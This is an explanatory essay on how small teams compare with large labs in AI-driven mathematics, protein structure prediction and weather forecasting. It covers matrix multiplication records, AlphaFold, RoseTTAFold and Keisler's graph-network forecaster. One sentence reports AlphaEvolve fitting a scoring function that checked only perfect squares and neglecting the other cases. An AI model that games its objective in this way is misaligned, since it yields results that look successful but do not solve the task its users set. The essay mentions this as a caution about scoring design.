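In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021), Adam Zsolt Wagner, a mathematician then at Tel Aviv University, looked for counterexamples in graph theory, the study of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). He treated drawing a graph as a one-player game. A graph with 19 vertices has 19 × 18/2 = 171 possible edges. A neural network takes the possible edges one at a time and outputs a probability of including each.

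1. The network draws a large batch of graphs, using its probabilities to decide on each edge at random.
2. The program scores the finished graphs and discards all but the best few percent.
3. Training makes the choices that led to those graphs more likely.
4. The very best graphs stay in the next batch, in some runs until better ones replace them.

The network was tiny, with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 4 units. It received no information about the problem except the scores, so Wagner could try a new conjecture by changing only the scoring function.

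His first example was a conjecture about two properties of a connected graph. The matching number, μ, is the size of the largest set of edges in which no two share a vertex. The largest eigenvalue, λ, is the only number for which one can give every vertex a positive value so that its neighbors' values add up to λ times its own. The conjecture was that λ + μ is at least √(n − 1) + 1 for any connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices.

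The program found a counterexample with 19 vertices. It has two hubs, each joined to eight vertices of its own, and one middle vertex joined to both hubs. If each hub has the value √10, the middle vertex 2 and all the others 1, then the neighbors of each vertex add up to √10 times its own value (for a hub, 8 + 2 = 10 = √10 × √10), so λ = √10. Every edge touches a hub, so μ = 2. The total is λ + μ ≈ 5.16, which is less than the conjectured minimum of √18 + 1 ≈ 5.24.

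The search usually took a few hours on an average PC. Wagner learned afterwards that Stevanović had already found a counterexample with 600 vertices.

The new results needed more human help. A counterexample to a conjecture by Aouchiche and Hansen about distances in graphs had to score zero or less. After a few days on graphs with 30 vertices, the program's best score was about 0.4. But Wagner noticed that all the best graphs had nearly the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle. He stopped the program, enlarged the shape himself and got a counterexample with 203 vertices. A graph of that size has 20,503 possible edges, compared with 435 for a graph with 30 vertices.

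The network also found a 48-vertex tree that refuted a conjecture by Collins, and Wagner then proved that infinitely many such trees exist. The network improved on a guess by Brualdi and Cao about matrices of zeros and ones. It also found a pair of 12-vertex graphs that settled a question by Hogben and Reinhart, though Wagner thought this was mostly luck. He refuted one more conjecture and settled another question using a standard optimization program without a neural network.

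Wagner said that he had not refuted any of the most famous conjectures. Probably few people had worked for long on the lesser-known ones he refuted, which fits Christiano's point about neglect. He presented only his successes, so his results don't show how often the method fails.

### AlphaTensor and the reply from Linz

Matrix multiplication had received much more attention. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The product of two 2×2 matrices has four entries, each a sum of two products, so the standard method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven, with more additions. The saving compounds because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

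*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero. AlphaTensor plays a game in which each move adds one multiplication to a scheme and subtracts one point from the score. It found a scheme for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first to use fewer than 49, and a 5×5 scheme with 96, where the record had been 98. Both work only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

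AlphaTensor had 13 authors. Its network trained for about a week on 64 cores of Google's TPU chips, while 1,600 copies of the program played games on newer TPUs.

Later the same month, two mathematicians at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, published a 5×5 scheme with 95 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂^{5×5}*, had started from AlphaTensor's scheme and changed it step by step until they could remove a multiplication. (The letters in the title are the initials of AlphaTensor's authors.)

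### How a flip works

The method, which Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, explained that December, makes random changes that keep a scheme correct. A scheme is a list of multiplications, with instructions for adding and subtracting the results to get each entry of the answer. A flip changes two multiplications that share a factor. In this example the shared factor is 2:

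| | First multiplication | Second multiplication | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 6 | 10 |
| After the flip | 2 × (3 + 5) = 16 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 10 |

The answer and the number of multiplications stay the same. But the new factor, 3 + 5, may match a factor elsewhere in the scheme, which makes new flips possible. After enough flips, the scheme may contain 2 × 3, 2 × 5 and 2 × (3 + 5) together. The third result is just the sum of the other two, so the program can drop that multiplication. (The real factors are sums of matrix entries, and the changes work whatever the entries are.)

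Kauers and Moosbauer's program could make 100 million flips within minutes, using almost no memory. For larger matrices, it collected 20,000 schemes with the same number of multiplications, ran random walks from them until it had 20,000 schemes with one fewer multiplication, and repeated the process.

The 95-multiplication scheme depended on DeepMind's work. Kauers and Moosbauer reached it within seconds by starting from AlphaTensor's scheme, but got only to 97 from the standard 5×5 method. They obtained other results without using AlphaTensor's schemes. They reached 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices from the standard method, and 60 modulo 2 for a 4×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix, compared with AlphaTensor's 63.

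They then tested whether their schemes could also work with ordinary numbers by trying to correct each one to hold modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. They had more than 100,000 schemes for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, and none passed the first step. A 5×5 scheme with 97 multiplications did pass, which beat the record of 98 for ordinary arithmetic.

A simple search by two people therefore matched or beat AlphaTensor on every small format, though in one case only by starting from AlphaTensor's scheme. DeepMind was still the first to show that fewer than 49 multiplications could be enough. AlphaTensor was also more flexible, since it could look for schemes that ran fast on a particular chip instead of only counting multiplications.

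### Records from 2025 and 2026

Other small groups improved the flip method. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima let the search occasionally add a multiplication to escape dead ends. In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025), Moosbauer and Michael Poole considered only schemes with certain symmetries, which left far fewer to search. Using computers at the University of Warwick and in Linz, they reduced the number of multiplications to 93 for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025), by Kauers and Isaac Wood, let the search move between matrix sizes by adding or removing rows and columns.

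Andrew Perminov, a researcher in Moscow, used this idea on a laptop and a desktop computer. His paper *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reports improvements to the best known count for 207 of 680 formats, from runs that lasted from several days to two weeks. Only about a tenth of the improvements came directly from flips, while most came from a better way of combining two schemes.

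In one of Perminov's examples, the first scheme multiplies a 2×3 matrix by a 3×4 matrix with 20 multiplications. If each entry is a block of numbers, every multiplication becomes a 2×4 by 4×2 matrix product, which takes 14 multiplications, so the total is 20 × 14 = 280. But eight of the 20 products form four pairs, each with a shared left factor. Each pair can be combined into a single 2×4 by 4×4 product, which takes 26 multiplications instead of 28. This reduces the total to 12 × 14 + 4 × 26 = 272.

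Faster hardware has also helped. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes a flip search that makes over a billion steps per second on one H200 graphics processor. Starting from the standard method, the search found a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications in about 40 seconds on average. At $2.60 an hour, the H100 price from the Stratego project, that would cost about three cents. Comparing this with AlphaTensor's week of training is not quite fair, because AlphaTensor learned many formats at once and nobody knew when it was trained that 47 was possible.

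The four researchers, all at Northeastern University in Boston, also set a new record of 245 for 7×7 matrices modulo 2, but did not keep track of how long that search took. In five-minute tests at equal rental prices, ordinary processors running an updated version of Kauers and Moosbauer's program would have done slightly better than graphics processors for 5×5 matrices, but worse for the other three sizes.

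DeepMind returned to the problem in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, in which language models suggest changes to a set of programs, a scoring function tests the results, and the best programs become the starting points for more changes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon presented a 48-multiplication scheme that doesn't need complex numbers.

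| Matrices | Arithmetic | Fewest known multiplications, oldest record first |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 (Strassen, 1969), 47 (AlphaTensor, 2022) |
| 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 (Strassen, 1969), 48 (AlphaEvolve, 2025) |
| 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98, 96 (AlphaTensor, October 2022), 95 (Kauers and Moosbauer, October 2022), 93 (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) |
| 5×5 | Ordinary | 98, 97 (Kauers and Moosbauer, December 2022), 93 (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) |
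| 6×6 | Ordinary | 160, 153 (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) |
| 7×7 | Modulo 2 | 248 (Perminov, 2025), 245 (Medley and colleagues, 2026) |

(The third row leaves out a record from 2024 by Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima.)

DeepMind set both 4×4 records, and small groups hold the records for larger matrices. The practical gains are modest. Doubling the size of a large matrix multiplies the work by 7 with Strassen's method and by 6.93 with a 48-multiplication 4×4 scheme. The 5×5 scheme would need to drop from 93 multiplications to 91 to beat Strassen's method for very large matrices.

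No computer search has found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with fewer than the 23 multiplications in the scheme Julian Laderman published in 1976, although the best proven lower bound is 19. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (November 2026) presents a large collection of schemes that all use 23. A recent series of papers has reduced the number of additions such schemes need from 60 to 52.

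### Olympiad geometry on a laptop

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. A language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a second program derives whatever follows by fixed rules. In early 2024, DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 problems, while an older algebraic technique called Wu's method had solved 10.

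Wu's method is named after the mathematician Wen-Tsun Wu (not KataGo's David Wu). It turns a geometry problem into equations and checks whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the others. For example, a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0) has a diameter from A = (−1, 0) to B = (1, 0). If C = (x, y) is any other point on the circle, then x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines CA and CB meet at a right angle if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. Multiplying this out gives x² + y² − 1 = 0 again, so the angle at C is a right angle. Olympiad problems produce many equations, and the method eliminates the unknowns one by one.

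Researchers in Hyderabad, Tübingen and Cambridge repeated the test of Wu's method. They also combined it with classical deduction, in which a program keeps applying standard rules about angles, ratios and distances. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) gives these results for the same 30 problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | 10 |
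| Wu's method, tested again | 15 |
| Wu's method with classical deduction | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |

The combination that solved 21 ran on a laptop without a graphics processor, with a limit of five minutes per problem, so all 30 problems would take at most two and a half hours. AlphaGeometry solved only four more problems than this well-tuned combination of old methods. DeepMind's comparison had made Wu's method look much weaker than it was.

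*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) points out that Wu's method can take a great deal of time and memory, and that its algebra means little to human readers. The 30 problems were easier for AlphaGeometry than olympiad geometry in general. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the original program solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 83% of the 30. The laptop method's 70% may be inflated in the same way.

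DeepMind's second version, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84% of the full set. Researchers have also continued to work on simpler solvers, such as the one in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), which uses rules of thumb to choose which extra points and lines to draw.

### Searching with borrowed language models

Small groups can now build on language models that others have trained. OpenEvolve, for example, is a free program modeled on AlphaEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a search based on OpenEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible without certain patterns. As in Wagner's work, a program can check each grid exactly.

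This kind of search needs a carefully designed scoring function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem in which AlphaEvolve was told to find a construction for every whole number n but was scored only on perfect squares. It found the best answer for every perfect square, sometimes without identifying why the answer worked, but for only some of the other numbers.

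AlphaEvolve improves its programs but doesn't change the language model that writes them. TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), also keeps training the model while it works on a problem, using the scores of its own attempts. With an openly available model, it beat the best earlier result on almost every problem its developers tried. They reported their results on all of these problems, which is stronger evidence than a selection of successes. TTT-Discover also did better than a rival method that used the same model and the same amount of computing, so the improvement came from the method.

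Training a large model is expensive, even for one problem. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) therefore trains only a small model to suggest changes, while a larger, fixed model writes the full solution.

These projects all depend on a model that someone else trained at great expense. Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a model and a team pays $500 to use it on one problem. The team spends only $500 plus its own time, but its result also depends on the $100 million. The same is true of an open model that is free to download, because someone still had to pay to train it. Wagner's network and the flip searches needed no such model, so they are much better examples of what a small team can do with little computing.

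The largest set of AI results in mathematics came from a company using its own model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about 9% of them. In August 2025, the survey *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) had listed no breakthroughs in graph theory by language models, but predicted that they would come.

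Many of these results are harder to check than a graph or a multiplication scheme, because a single mistake can invalidate a long proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and people have to check the others carefully.

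None of the small projects covers nearly as wide a range of problems as OpenAI's model. Several groups took four years to develop flip searches, which only find ways to multiply matrices, while that model usually needed one prompt to attack a new problem. But a specialized search can set records cheaply on a problem that suits it, as Perminov did with two ordinary computers four months before OpenAI's release.

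## Protein structure and weather: small groups before and after the large laboratories

Checking a predicted protein structure or a weather forecast requires measuring the real thing, whereas anyone can check a multiplication scheme immediately. Both fields have large public archives of measurements, which researchers use to train and test programs. In both, a small group or a single researcher published an important method before DeepMind took the lead.

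### How CASP tests protein predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the order of the amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Researchers test programs for predicting the shape at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organizers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have only just solved or are still solving, and give the competing groups three weeks to predict the structures. The hardest targets, called free-modeling targets, have no detectable relatives among the known structures.

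The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of residues that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) Mohammed AlQuraishi, who has competed at CASP, explains in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that random predictions score about 20 and predictions with roughly the right overall shape score about 50. Scores above 90 require nearly all the details to be right.

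### Jinbo Xu's contact maps

The best clue to a protein's shape comes from related proteins in other species. Suppose residues 10 and 80 touch. If a mutation makes one of them larger, a mutation that makes the other smaller can restore the fit, so the two positions tend to change together during evolution. Programs look for such pairs and predict that they are in contact, which usually means less than 8 ångströms apart.

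Most earlier programs predicted contacts between residues more or less one pair at a time. Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago instead predicted all the contacts in a protein at once, treating the table of all pairs like an image. This helps because contacts form patterns. If residue 10 touches 80 and residue 12 touches 82, two stretches of the chain may run side by side, and 11 probably touches 81.

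*Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2017), by Wang, Sun, Xu and two others, describes the method. The team used a residual network, a design that had won image-recognition contests in 2015. Each block of the network takes an input X, calculates a correction f(X) and passes on X + f(X). When no correction is useful, a block can pass X on unchanged, which makes it practical to train networks with many layers. The team's network had about 60 layers, and one with more than 100 would not fit in the 12 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card.

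They trained it on 6,767 proteins with known structures, leaving out any that closely resembled the test proteins. For a test protein with L residues, they took the L most likely predicted contacts between residues at least 24 places apart in the chain and counted how many were real.

| Test proteins | Xu's group | MetaPSICOV, the best program at CASP in 2014 | CCMpred, which uses only paired mutations |
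|---|---|---|---|
| 105 from CASP in 2014 | 55% | 35% | 23% |
| 76 hard ones from CAMEO, a weekly test | 42% | 25% | 15% |
| 398 from cell membranes | 47% | 30% | 21% |

Much of the improvement came from the network's depth. A nine-layer version was about ten percentage points less accurate on the most likely contacts. When the group fed the predicted contacts into a simple folding program, at least one of the program's five best models had the right overall shape for 203 of the 579 test proteins, compared with 79 with MetaPSICOV's contacts. An unfinished version of the network also had the best contact score on the free-modeling targets at CASP in 2016.

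Contacts don't distinguish residues 9 ångströms apart from residues 40 ångströms apart, so Xu (2018) predicted the distances themselves in *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*. Xu then folded 21 of 37 hard CASP targets within four hours on a computer with 20 processors.

Two other programs at CASP in 2018 had also extended deep residual networks from predicting contacts to predicting distances, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. One was AlphaFold, DeepMind's first entry. AlQuraishi believed that DeepMind and Xu had come up with distance prediction independently, but both methods built on contact-prediction networks that were already public, and Xu's group had developed the first major one.

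### AlphaFold comes first twice

The first AlphaFold made better use of the predicted distances than Xu's program did. Suppose the network gives a 50% chance that two residues are 6 ångströms apart and a 45% chance that they are 12 apart. Xu's program would have kept only the most likely distance, 6. AlphaFold kept all the probabilities and looked for the structure that fit them best overall, so it could have placed the residues 12 apart if the rest of the protein required it.

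*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold won the free-modeling category of CASP13 in 2018 with 52.8 points, against 36.6 for the next group. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi counted about ten DeepMind researchers, while dozens of academic groups with perhaps a few hundred people had been working on the problem, some for decades. He contrasted this with Go, which only a handful of researchers had studied. Protein structure is therefore a clear exception to Christiano's remark that big jumps come where few people work.

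It is less clear how much DeepMind's resources mattered. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of the improvement came from simple ideas and half from engineering the network, and he doubted that the team would have found the ideas if it couldn't have tried so many designs quickly. He also thought that Xu's group and Yang Zhang's second-place group together knew enough to build something that might have rivaled AlphaFold. But academic groups kept their methods secret until each CASP was over, so they could learn from one another only every two years.

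The margin in 2020 was far larger. DeepMind had completely redesigned the program, and the article on AlphaFold 2 has 34 authors. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and its median GDT_TS was 92.4. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the end of the decade.

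Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that many contributed to its accuracy, so no single idea accounts for this lead. For example, the network checks distances in groups of three because they have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, A can't be more than 9 from C. The network also predicted structures for about 350,000 proteins whose structures were unknown, then trained on the confident predictions.

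One training run of AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, or some 34,000 core-hours, and the finished system needed several runs. AlQuraishi called this a lot of computing by academic standards, but it was not impossible for a university. DeepMind's main advantage was probably a team that could develop and test all the parts together, though AlphaFold 2 is also evidence that scale is valuable more generally.

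### RoseTTAFold, built from an outline

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose program had come second, started to develop a similar system before DeepMind had published its method. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's talk at the CASP meeting contained almost no details. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what the talk did reveal:

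- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, not from statistics that summarized them.
- It used attention, which lets a network connect distant parts of the chain directly, in place of the image-style layers that Xu had introduced.
- Information passed back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between residues.
- Another network then refined the positions of the atoms, and worked the same way however the protein was turned in space.
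- Training adjusted all the parts together to improve the final structure.

Baek and colleagues tried many combinations of these features. Their best two-track network was considerably better than the laboratory's earlier program. They then added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates, which exchanged information with the other two throughout. AlphaFold 2 introduced the coordinates only after it had finished processing the sequences and distances. A third track can help if, for instance, the sequences suggest that two residues touch but the coordinates place another part of the chain between them. The network can then revise all three tracks. With the same training data, the three-track network, RoseTTAFold, was more accurate than the two-track one.

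Memory was the main limit. The group could not train on large proteins whole, so they used 260-residue samples, each taken from two places in the chain, and combined the predictions for many such samples. The main article doesn't state what hardware they trained on or for how long, but predictions could run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. After a search of about an hour and a half for related sequences, the card could predict the backbone of a protein with fewer than 400 residues in about ten minutes.

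On the 2020 CASP targets, RoseTTAFold clearly beat the second-ranked group's predictions but was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. That was not a blind test, because the contest was already over. In a blind test on CAMEO in May and June 2021, it beat all the other servers on 69 medium and hard targets. (AlphaFold 2 was not among them.)

Baek and colleagues suggested that AlphaFold 2 might still be ahead because their hardware limited the size of their networks, the designs differed, or DeepMind used several processors for days on a single prediction. The last reason probably explains little of the difference, since Jumper and colleagues later found that AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate without its repeated runs.

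RoseTTAFold's models were accurate enough to help crystallographers, who often need a good model of a protein before they can interpret their X-ray data. The models worked in four cases where known structures had not been good enough and models from the laboratory's earlier program had also failed.

The laboratory had a working system on CAMEO less than six months after DeepMind's talk. Like KataGo, RoseTTAFold came after a large company had shown that such a result was possible, so it provides little evidence about whether the first advance required a large team. The project was not tiny, either, since its article has 32 authors, almost as many as AlphaFold 2's, although many worked at other institutions and seem to have contributed experiments on particular proteins.

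Since then, academic groups have been able to use DeepMind's programs directly. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) compared AlphaFold 3 with methods based on AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better at predicting how several proteins fit together, but the difference disappeared when the AlphaFold 2 methods generated very many candidate structures. More computing during prediction therefore made up for an older network, as search had made up for a cheaper blueprint in poker.

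### A weather model that one person trained for $370

Weather services forecast by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on some of the world's largest computers. In the single-author paper *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Ryan Keisler trained a neural network on past weather to do the same job.

The model describes the atmosphere on a grid with one point per degree of latitude and longitude, 65,160 points in all. At each point it stores six quantities at 13 heights: temperature, humidity, wind in three directions, and the altitude at which the air has a certain pressure. That makes about five million numbers. The model then moves the weather forward in steps of six hours:

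1. It combines the values from neighboring grid points into 5,882 new points, spaced evenly around the globe about 330 km apart. The original points crowd together near the poles, which wastes computation.
2. Each new point exchanges information with its immediate neighbors, nine times in a row. Conditions about 3,000 km away can therefore affect the result.
3. The model converts the result back to the original grid as a predicted change over six hours, and adds it to the current weather.
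4. It uses the new state as the starting point for the next step.

The forecasting program is a graph neural network, so called because its points and the links between neighboring points form a graph. It produces a five-day forecast in 20 steps, which takes 0.8 seconds on one graphics processor.

Keisler trained the model on weather from 36 of the years between 1979 and 2020 and kept the other six for validation and testing. Toward the end of training, the model had to predict 12 steps in a row, so that it learned to limit how much errors build up. One of the most important choices was to divide each error by the amount that the quantity typically changes in three hours, so that errors in different quantities could be compared. If temperature typically changes by 1 degree in that time and wind by 2 meters per second, a 1-degree error in temperature counts the same as a 2-meter-per-second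 error in wind.

The final run took five and a half days on one Nvidia A100, or 132 GPU-hours, and cost about $370. That is 1% of the estimated cost of KataGo's main run in 2019. The $370 does not include Keisler's time or what he described as a large number of small experiments.

### How the forecasts scored

The usual score for a weather forecast is the root-mean-square error. Researchers square the error at each point, average the squares and take the square root. Points near the poles represent less area, so they count for less in the average, and a point at 60 degrees latitude counts half as much as one on the equator. If a temperature forecast is off by 1 degree on the equator and 2 degrees at latitude 60, the score is √((1 × 1² + 0.5 × 2²)/1.5) ≈ 1.4 degrees.

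This score favors cautious forecasts. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 0 or 10 degrees, always forecasting 5 gives an error of 5. Forecasting either 0 or 10 is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 the other half, for a root-mean-square error of 7.1. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) notes that the average of 50 forecasts often scores very well even though it isn't a realistic picture of the weather. Keisler's forecasts became smoother over time, which may have helped their scores.

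Keisler's model beat the two best earlier learned models, which had predicted far fewer quantities on coarser grids. It also generally beat the global model that the American weather service used in 2020. *Beyond Grid Data* (2024) describes Keisler's model as comparable to that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Keisler also called it comparable, but wrote in the caption to his detailed comparison that it generally did worse than the European model.

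The comparison also had several limits, which Keisler set out:

- It judged all the models at a scale of one or two degrees, although the physical models work in much finer detail, with points about 10 km apart.
- The physical models had made real forecasts, while Keisler's started from data prepared afterward, which could include observations from up to 12 hours later. He corrected for this roughly by treating each of his forecasts as six hours shorter, so a 24-hour forecast counted as an 18-hour one.
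- It left out the tropics.
- Beyond about six days, his model began to produce false hexagonal patterns.

Keisler's model therefore fell short of the standard for a superhuman result in science, which is to beat the best earlier method. But one person had come close to that method for the price of a cheap laptop, in a field where governments had been improving their forecasts for decades.

### GraphCast and Pangu-Weather

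Ten months later, DeepMind published a larger graph network, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). The network used a grid four times as fine in each direction and linked points over both short and long distances.

| | Keisler's model | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1 | 18 |
| Grid spacing | 1 degree | 0.25 degrees |
| Quantities predicted | 78 at each point | Hundreds |
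| Time to make a forecast | 0.8 seconds for 5 days | Under a minute for 10 days |
| Compared with ECMWF's model | Generally worse | Better |

*Decomposing weather forecasting into advection and convection with neural networks* (2024) calls GraphCast a "superior follow-up" to Keisler's model.

Keisler's own design, though, drew heavily on a 2021 DeepMind method for simulating physical systems such as fluids. Three of that method's four authors later worked on GraphCast, so DeepMind might have developed it without him. He was still the first to show that the approach could compete with some of the physical models.

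Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, also used a grid of 0.25 degrees. It combined networks that made steps of different lengths, up to 24 hours, to reduce the number of steps over which errors could build up. Similarly, Keisler's model had done better with six-hour steps than with three-hour steps, probably because it needed half as many.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that weather services have quickly adopted and extended learned models. These services also benefit from the models' low cost, because they can run many slightly different forecasts to see how uncertain the forecast is.

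### What the public archives contributed

All these programs learned from data that others had spent decades collecting, largely with public money. By the time of AlphaFold 2, experimenters had measured the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and deposited them in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can use. If each structure had taken one person only six months, the total would be 50,000 years of work.

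AlphaFold 2 also needed the sequences of related proteins, most of which have no measured structure. One of its databases contained 2.2 billion sequences, including many from soil and the sea. When Jumper and colleagues left out either of the two largest collections of environmental sequences, the average score on the 2020 targets fell by less than one point, but it fell by 6.1 points when they left out both.

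For weather, the equivalent is ERA5, ECMWF's record of the atmosphere for every hour since 1950. Weather stations, balloons and satellites don't cover every place at every moment, so ECMWF uses a physical model to combine their observations into a complete and consistent picture. Keisler downloaded a small part of ERA5, about two terabytes. His network therefore learned from the physical models it was competing with, as well as from the observations.

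These archives explain how five people could change protein prediction and how one person could train a global weather model for $370. They don't explain why DeepMind beat the academic groups, because everyone could use them. Without ERA5, Keisler would have had nothing to train on, and even a finished model needs a weather service to supply the current state of the atmosphere. When he tried his method on live forecasts, he had to train a new version on the American service's data and wait for the service to publish its first results. In the one example he gives, his model predicted a change in the ten-day forecast 22 minutes before the service published it.

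## What the small budgets leave out

Keisler's $370 paid for one training run. It didn't cover his time or his experiments, and the archive he trained on was free. Most of the other budgets leave out similar things. The table compares the main cases and marks unknowns with a question mark. The years run from the start of the work to the main result.

| Case | People | Years | Final run | Who supplied the machines | Main inherited resources |
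|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1 | 1987–1993 | About 5 months on one workstation | IBM | TD(λ), the standard training method for neural networks |
| Chinook | About 5 | 1989–1994 | No training, but at least 300,000 machine-hours for the endgame databases | University of Alberta, Lawrence Livermore, Silicon Graphics | Search methods from chess, Bryant's openings |
| Logistello | 1 | ?–1997 | ? | ? | Tree search |
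| DeepStack | 10 | ?–2016 | 1.5 million core-hours and 4,400 GPU-hours | A research cluster in Quebec | Regret minimization, safe subgame solving |
| Libratus | 2 | ?–2017 | About 15 million core-hours | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | The same, plus CFR+ |
| Xu's contact maps | 5 | ?–2017 | ? | ? | Protein Data Bank, residual networks |
| Pluribus | 2, plus 12 helpers | 2017–2019 | 12,400 core-hours | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | Libratus and the laboratory's code |
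| KataGo | 1 | 2018–2019 | 12,300 GPU-hours | Jane Street | AlphaZero's method, ideas from other Go programs |
| RoseTTAFold | 32 | 2020–2021 | ? | ? | Outline of AlphaFold 2, Protein Data Bank |
| Wagner's counterexamples | 1 | ?–2021 | Hours to days on a PC | ? | Published conjectures |
| 5×5 scheme with 95 multiplications | 2 | ?–2022 | Seconds | ? | AlphaTensor's scheme |
| Keisler's weather model | 1 | ?–2022 | 132 GPU-hours | ? | ERA5, DeepMind's simulation method |
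| Ataraxos | 6 | ?–2025 | 3,072 GPU-hours | New York University | Theory from 2023, DeepNash's example |
| Generals.io program | 3 | ?–2026 | 672 GPU-hours | ? | Ideas from Ataraxos |

Twelve of the 14 teams had six people or fewer, not counting helpers. At least six of the final runs would have cost under $10,000. But the starting date is clear in only five cases, so nobody can work out how much labor most of these projects took. "Small" usually describes the headcount or the final run, because those are the figures researchers publish.

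Labor makes up the largest share of total cost in the projects where computing was cheapest. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and Brown and Sandholm each spent just one year on Pluribus, their time cost $200,000, about 1,400 times the $144 spent on computing for the final run. The same amount of work on Libratus would have cost about as much as its computing.

### Experiments before the final run

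Denain and Wu's low share for OpenAI's final runs, 9.6% of its research computing in 2024, comes from a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing in AI. Journalists had seen OpenAI's figures for investors, which were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing. The accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two, so OpenAI would have used $2 billion of research computing in 2024, for a total of $5 billion including training.

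Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs cost. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per processor per hour. The low figures together give about $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion. This range adds much more uncertainty than the accounting does. Spreading the research cost over one year or three would change the final runs' share only to 12% or 8%, whereas GPT-4.5 alone would make up 24% of the total if it cost $1.2 billion.

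The other 90% paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu note that they measured spending, not calculations performed. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because processors sit idle more often during experiments while people fix errors or wait for the next job.

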